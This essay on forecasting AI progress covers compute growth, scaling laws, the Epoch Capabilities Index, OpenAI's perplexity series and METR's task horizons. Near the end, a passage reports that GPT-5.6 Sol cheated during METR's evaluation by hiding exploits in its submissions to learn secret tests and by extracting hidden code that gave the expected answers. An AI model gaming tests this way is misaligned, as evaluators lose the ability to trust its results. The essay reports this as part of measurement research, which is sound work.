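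Run length is the factor closest to a limit, because a developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and algorithms available at the start. Suppose progress in both raises the value of a day of training at a continuous rate *g* per year, and the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. The value of a run of *L* years is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches the limit given by Epoch AI, which expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold if everything else stayed the same.

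The same growth can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper compute. On Epoch's dashboard, the cost of a frontier run rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. About three quarters of the growth, again on a logarithmic scale, therefore comes from higher spending. Moravec held the price fixed, whereas a forecaster who extends the training-compute curve is mostly predicting that companies will keep multiplying their budgets.

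### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters express the gain as a multiplier *A* and define effective compute as

*E* = *C* × *A*

where *A* is the number of times more compute the methods of a reference date would have needed. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ in terms of 2024 methods.

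Researchers infer *A* by comparing the performance of models from different years, because they cannot count it as they count operations, and their estimates vary. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, cite a 25-fold fall between 2012 and 2018 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch estimates threefold a year for recent models, with an interval from two to six. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure how much the tasks that AI agents complete have grown in length, and attribute to *A* the growth that compute does not explain. They estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

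If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling about every three months. Epoch's interval for efficiency puts the growth anywhere from tenfold to thirtyfold a year, and after five years the high projection is 243 times the low one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought that effective compute a million times GPT-4's was possible within the cost and hardware limits it foresaw. Reaching that level would take about five years at fifteenfold growth a year and six at tenfold. These times are closer than the interval suggests because, when growth is this fast, even a large gap in compute takes little time to close. However, a million-fold increase in effective compute is only as meaningful as the efficiency multiplier used to calculate it.

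### When spending meets a budget

A forecaster can turn the cost trend into a date. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in mid-2025, by Epoch's estimate. Suppose that the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year and that no company will spend more than $50 billion on one. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend that much on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest run reaches the budget after

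ln(50 / 0.5) / ln(3.5) ≈ 3.7 years

or in early 2029. With chips improving at the current rate, it would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. A budget ten times larger would postpone the end by less than two years.

The budget is the doubtful part of this calculation. If final runs take only 10% of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a company with a $50 billion run would need to spend $500 billion on research compute, so money could run short well before 2029. Developers could delay that by moving compute from experiments to final runs, but they would then know less about what to train.

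Lohn and Musser made the same argument at the start of 2022, using OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and the rates Google charged for its AI chips. If the trend continued, the largest model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as a peak year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Halving computing prices every two years would delay that last point only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

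They were right about that trend. Their line implies a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2025, and Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that. But the line had been too steep from the start. Sevilla and colleagues published slower growth rates a month later, and according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, many analyses that relied on OpenAI's post had overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

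Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend less on scaling and more on algorithms and specialised applications, but this forecast was less accurate. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, or slightly more than fourfold a year. In a follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, their institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still saw signs of weakening demand for the largest models. Yet the success of ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, had already raised the amount investors would pay, and the computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023.

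### Money, chips, power and data

The current limits are easier to quantify than those of 2022. Epoch estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies building the data centres. Revenue is rising too, with Anthropic's annualised revenue growing from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

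For now, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the chip industry increases supply by taking a larger share of what it makes. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need to spend over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

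Chip supply is growing more slowly than in 2023, with the computing power sold each quarter now increasing about 2.5-fold a year. Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year.

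Epoch's researchers concluded in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach that level in spring 2029, so growth could slow modestly and still get there by 2030.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023. Running together for nine months at 40% utilisation, they would perform just under 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If the world's stock tripled every year until the end of 2028, a training run of that size would need only about 4% of it, so the supply of chips alone would not rule it out.

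Power looks harder to secure. At the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, the run would draw about 23 GW, twelve times the company's capacity at the time. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year while its electricity use has tripled, so its computing per watt has grown by about a third a year. If that continues, the run might need only 10 GW by the end of 2028. OpenAI's internal forecast for its total capacity in 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The largest data centres are only now approaching 1 GW and take about two years to build, so a developer would have to spread the run over several sites. These limits don't rule out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but it would take most of the capacity that the best-supplied company expects to have a year or so earlier.

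There are fewer public numbers on data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a run with four hundred times the compute of Grok 4 would need twenty times as much text if the developer raised both equally. Epoch says developers could run short of good text for pre-training, or of the environments in which reasoning models learn by trial and error. Developers can have one model write training text for another, but they do not disclose how well this works at such a scale. The practice also makes training compute harder to measure, because there is no agreement on whether the total should include the compute of the model that writes the text.

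### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect on AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

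Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute that developers spend on experiments, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing in proportion to it. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates over the period, it follows that

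growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

with *c* constant. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, because a shortage of compute slows the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs.

To test this, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers divided compute between model size and data. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

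They then used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, under which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that projection, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. More distant targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves, a target that the old trend would have reached one year into the slowdown comes one year late, and one it would have reached five years in comes five years late. When they allowed for the flattening, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability came seven years late instead of two.

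The direction of this result is more convincing than the dates. Any two straight-line trends over the same six years are proportional whether or not one causes the other, and a test on two model families can't settle whether there is a causal link. The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Accounting for human staff hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that did research themselves could increase the supply of labour much faster than hiring does, and the paper states that its model stops applying if that produces rapid progress without more chips. METR's later finding that compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration is another reason to be cautious about assuming a fixed proportion.

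### Which limits would show early

A shortage of money, chips or power should appear in public data before it affects released models. Cloud companies announce their spending plans a year ahead, and chip makers report sales every quarter. Installing chips takes weeks to months, and Denain and Wu allow another quarter between spending on research compute and the release of a model. Epoch tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. Because data centres take about two years to build, a drop in new gigawatt-scale sites in 2027 would point to less compute in 2029.

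Slower growth in chip sales doesn't by itself reliably signal slower AI progress, though. Sales growth fell from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, yet Epoch's combined score for the best models across many benchmarks has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The leading developers were buying a growing share of the chips. Their share of world compute is therefore worth tracking alongside sales, because once it stops rising, their compute can grow no faster than the industry's.

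Outsiders would get no such warning of a data shortage. Developers do not publish how much usable text they have left or how many practice environments they can build, and they no longer reliably publish the size of their training runs. Outsiders would probably notice the shortage first in the models themselves.

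## Scaling laws: from compute to loss to test scores

A company that knows how much compute its next model will use still has to estimate how good the model will be. Since about 2020, AI companies have done part of this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This error is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 1.95 when *p* is one in seven.

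### Fitting the curve

A developer first trains many small models that differ in their number of parameters and amount of training text, and measures each model's loss on text kept out of training. The developer then fits a formula with a few adjustable constants to those losses. For a model too expensive to train more than once, the developer can enter the planned number of parameters and amount of text into the formula to get the expected loss before paying to train it.

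Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For a model with *N* parameters that reads *D* tokens, the formula was

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for having limited text. *E* is what would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty.

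DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its expected loss is

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using roughly the same compute. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

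### Two corrections

Gopher was too large for its data because its designers had followed the best evidence of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found that loss fell along straight lines on logarithmic axes, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They calculated from those lines that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The gap widens with scale. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the OpenAI rule gives about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, and the DeepMind rule gives about 32 times each.

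Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the OpenAI rule's error to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Developers normally lower it gradually until the run ends. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its runs and taken losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the OpenAI rule and then corrected the sources of its error one at a time. They found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. The rule was off because the OpenAI team had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and had not tuned its training settings separately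 for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule was therefore right, but their explanation of the older rule's failure was probably wrong.

The constants in their formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published constants fitted those points poorly and were inconsistent with the paper's two other methods of finding the best model size. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the DeepMind researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early.

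The refitted constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. For Chinchilla's compute, they give an optimal model size of about 73 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind built. The published constants give about 33 billion. The table compares the losses the two sets predict, including for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 20 tokens of text per parameter. Epoch AI considered a run of that size feasible by 2030.

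| Training run | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Unlimited parameters and text | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for the models of 2022, so a forecaster who checked them only against existing models would hardly notice a difference. For a run with 340,000 times Chinchilla's compute, their predictions differ by about 0.1, and the refit predicts a third less improvement. OpenAI's 2020 trend lines were an even clearer case of a precise law that was wrong. They fit the data closely over seven orders of magnitude, but this could not reveal a mistake in how the team had set up the runs. Others found the mistake by training models in a different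 way.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The strongest early success came in 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI described how it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It used a formula with compute as the only input,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

and fitted it to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the big run had started, without using any of its partial results, and the final loss landed almost on the curve.

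OpenAI predicted a number for a model that did not yet exist, and the prediction was right across four orders of magnitude of compute. Simon had nothing like this in 1957. But this is one case, OpenAI published the prediction only after it had worked, and the chart omits the actual compute. OpenAI also used the same training method at every size, so the result does not show that such a curve holds when the method changes.

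The same report contains a more modest attempt to predict an ability. OpenAI used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. The forecast covered only some of the problems, which OpenAI sorted into groups by difficulty, and it was too high for the easiest group. On another test, which asks whether a bet was sensible given what the bettor knew at the time, larger models had done progressively worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered every question correctly.

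### Why test scores are harder to predict

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On tasks like adding three-digit numbers, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes, and beyond some size their scores rose steeply, even though loss had fallen smoothly throughout.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%, so gradual improvement in the model can look like a jump. They found that many of the jumps became smooth slopes under a scoring rule that gives partial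 credit.

This helps a forecaster who can measure *p* in small models, where the score is still near zero. The jump still matters, since a program with one wrong line may be worthless and a user may only care about the perfect answer. Partial credit is also not always enough for a forecast. A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and other colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked at multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right option depends on the probability it gives to that option and to each of the wrong ones. The probability of the right option improves fairly predictably with compute, but the probabilities of the wrong options change much less predictably. Each step from raw probabilities to a percentage of correct answers also weakens the link with compute.

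*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results for 46 tasks. As loss fell, performance improved along a roughly predictable line on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Changes that look harmless, such as measuring loss on a different text, could alter which training data seemed best. The models were mostly small, so the 39% may not hold for today's frontier models, but the paper is a good reason to distrust a chart that shows a predictable trend on a single task.

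Some forecasts of test scores have been accurate. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a two-step forecast of its largest model's score on a science test, first from compute to the loss on the correct answers, and then from that loss to the score. The forecast was only slightly too low. An index that averages many tasks is easier to predict than a single task, because individual surprises partly cancel. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead and was off by 18 percentage points on a typical single task, but by only 6 on the average of a group of hard tasks.

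### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average would not work for long, because models soon get nearly everything right on old tests and older models were never run on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating how hard each test is at the same time as how capable each model is. The expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D* is

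score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get 50%. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that come closest to all the scores it has. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them.

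The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A gain of 14 points is therefore 70% of the distance between those two models, not a 14% increase in intelligence. Whether progress looks like a straight line or a curve depends partly on the formula.

With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the slower pace had continued, the best score would have been about 144 in June 2026. Instead, it was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A forecaster who extended the curve in mid-2024 would have greatly underestimated progress.

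The slope of each line depends on a somewhat rough classification, since Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, a width equal to about five months of progress at the current rate, so a slowdown over a few months cannot be distinguished from noise. After Claude Fable 5, no model released by mid-August beat the record, which was by then two points below the trend line and could have looked like the start of a plateau. A later, undated listing on Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini* gives a best score of 173. The trend projects a score of 170 for the end of 2026, with a range from 166 to 176.

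### OpenAI's perplexity series

Most leading companies had meanwhile begun to keep their models' loss secret. On 22 November 2026 (the date given in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026), OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has had pre-training but no post-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, calls the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

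OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, equivalent to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These log-perplexities can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

The path between those points is uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's graph as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a steep improvement starting with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work.

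While the graph was flat, the ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. If the graph is right, nearly all of that gain came from what OpenAI did after pre-training, or from letting models reason at length before they answer. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, since such reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the base model's loss. The index also shows no clear sign of the steep fall of 2026, as it was still climbing at its usual rate in June. The later score of 173 may reflect that fall, but one model above a trend line is weak evidence.

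The flat stretch itself is in doubt. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A larger vocabulary makes tokens fewer and longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model has not got worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the graph understates the progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement; thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested it for comparisons between companies. In the only direct comparison so far, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base, with OpenAI's permission, on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

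Pachocki claims more broadly that this number tracks the arrival of new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and models below 0.8 showed what he calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the important results began with the model at 0.76. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

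*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the claim some outside support. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of three sizes and found that scores on several tests stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for all three. But they could locate that value only after the scores had moved. Pachocki likewise writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know what will appear at a loss of 0.70. thezvi adds that lower loss and better mathematics may go together partly because everything about the models was improving over the same period. The series would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had named the abilities before they appeared.

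### No date and no finish line

A scaling law does not include time. The formula gives the same loss for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP whether a company completes it in 2029 or in 2050. A forecaster who wants a year has to add a curve of compute over time, and any uncertainty about that curve makes the date uncertain too. Fivefold annual growth gives spring 2029, but a doubling time twice as long gives late 2032. OpenAI's series does have dates, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's proposal for developers to agree on limits tied to perplexity included neither a first limit nor a date. He does think AI systems could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027", but he doesn't derive that year from the curve. He expects it because something similar has just happened in mathematics. He may prove right, but arguing from recent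 successes in a neighbouring field is much closer to Simon's reasoning than to extrapolating a fitted line.

No value of the loss marks the point at which a system is generally intelligent. Even the loss that a person achieves on the same text doesn't mark it, since models passed that long ago. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people guess the next token of ordinary web text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 that could barely hold a conversation.

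## Task horizons: how the series is made and what it measures

Loss and the ECI have units that mean little outside AI research. METR's time horizons, which Whitfill and colleagues tied to compute, instead measure ability in hours of skilled human work. The calculation doesn't include the AI system's own working time, which may be far shorter or longer.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It soon became the favourite series of AGI forecasters, partly because a month-long task is easier to picture than a loss of 0.70.

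### From tasks to a success curve

METR starts by choosing tasks, 170 in the first version. *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, divides these into 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. An easy task might be looking up a fact, and a harder one might be training a program to sort images. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

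METR then pays software engineers to do the same tasks and times them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, describe the procedure for the current suite in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, if only the quickest engineers finish a hard task, it records a shorter time than a typical engineer would need.

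Next, each AI system attempts each task several times without human help, and the scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the system succeeds on a task that takes people time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, *α* reflects how capable the system is, and *β* sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family of variants less weight.

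The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, but METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take to do it, instead of inferring difficulty from the scores as the ECI does. This assumption lets METR express the result as a length of time, and much of the criticism is about whether it holds.

### Reading off the 50% and 80% horizons

At a success rate of 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80% the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. This gives

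*t*₈₀ = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/*β*)

If *β* = 0.6, doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds of success. The 80% horizon is then 2^−2.3, or about a fifth, of the 50% horizon. A system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time. If all systems had the same slope, both horizons would double at the same rate.

The estimated slopes differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first results for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, the latter no better than older models. The ratio is almost 11, which gives a slope of about 0.4. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026, the figures were at least 16 hours and about 4 hours, a ratio of 4. The 80% series alone would have shown no progress from Opus 4.5 and then a ninefold jump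 within months, so single readings at 80% also need caution.

### The series and its doubling times

To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line through the models that set a new record when they came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which was about seven months in the first version. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

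| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR publishes its data so that others can repeat the fit. The growth in task horizons is far larger than the errors in the estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times as long as GPT-4's, while the top of the widest revised interval is about four times the bottom.

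The rate of growth is less settled. It depends on which tasks METR includes and on the year in which the line begins.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth because it changed the estimates for existing models, not because it added new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it has no strict rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had not run the earliest models on the new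 tasks and reused their old estimates.

The starting year makes a bigger difference. A forecaster who starts the trend line in 2024 expects task horizons to grow 17-fold a year, while one who starts it in 2019 expects less than fourfold growth. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the figure since 2024, which relies on even fewer models. Forecasters have to judge which past years the next ones will resemble, because no calculation can settle it. Other series provide evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a faster pace on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models by trial and error in those fields because computers can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

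### Where the earlier suite ran out

To measure a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used to calculate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the longest about 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of them, so the other 26 lengths were estimates.

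By then the best systems were solving many of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

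The results of a few tasks can change such a reading considerably. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours each and that *β* is 0.6. A system that solves five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. The formula gives 43 hours if the system solves seven and 6 hours if it solves three. Faulty scorers or badly guessed lengths in two tasks would be enough to cause either change. METR therefore gave the result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" when it added the model to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, and called measurements above that level unreliable with the tasks it had.

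Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. There is no obviously correct way to count a cheating run, because it shows that the model can get past the scorer but not whether it could have done the task.

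METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months, which fits the trend since 2023. The figure first published was seven months.

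Adding longer tasks restores the upper end of the scale, but makes it depend more on estimates of how long people take, because timing them is expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its engineers, four attempts at a task of 160 working hours would cost $32,000 to $64,000 before bonuses. Timing a suite with dozens of month-long tasks would cost millions of dollars, and the tasks might be too easy for the latest AI systems by the time the work was finished.

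### Equal multiples of length, unequal steps in difficulty

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are factors of ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether both steps add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, but estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming a straight line. In their main version, they inferred a separate difficulty for each task from which systems solved it, then drew a smooth curve through those difficulties that could bend but never fall as tasks got longer.

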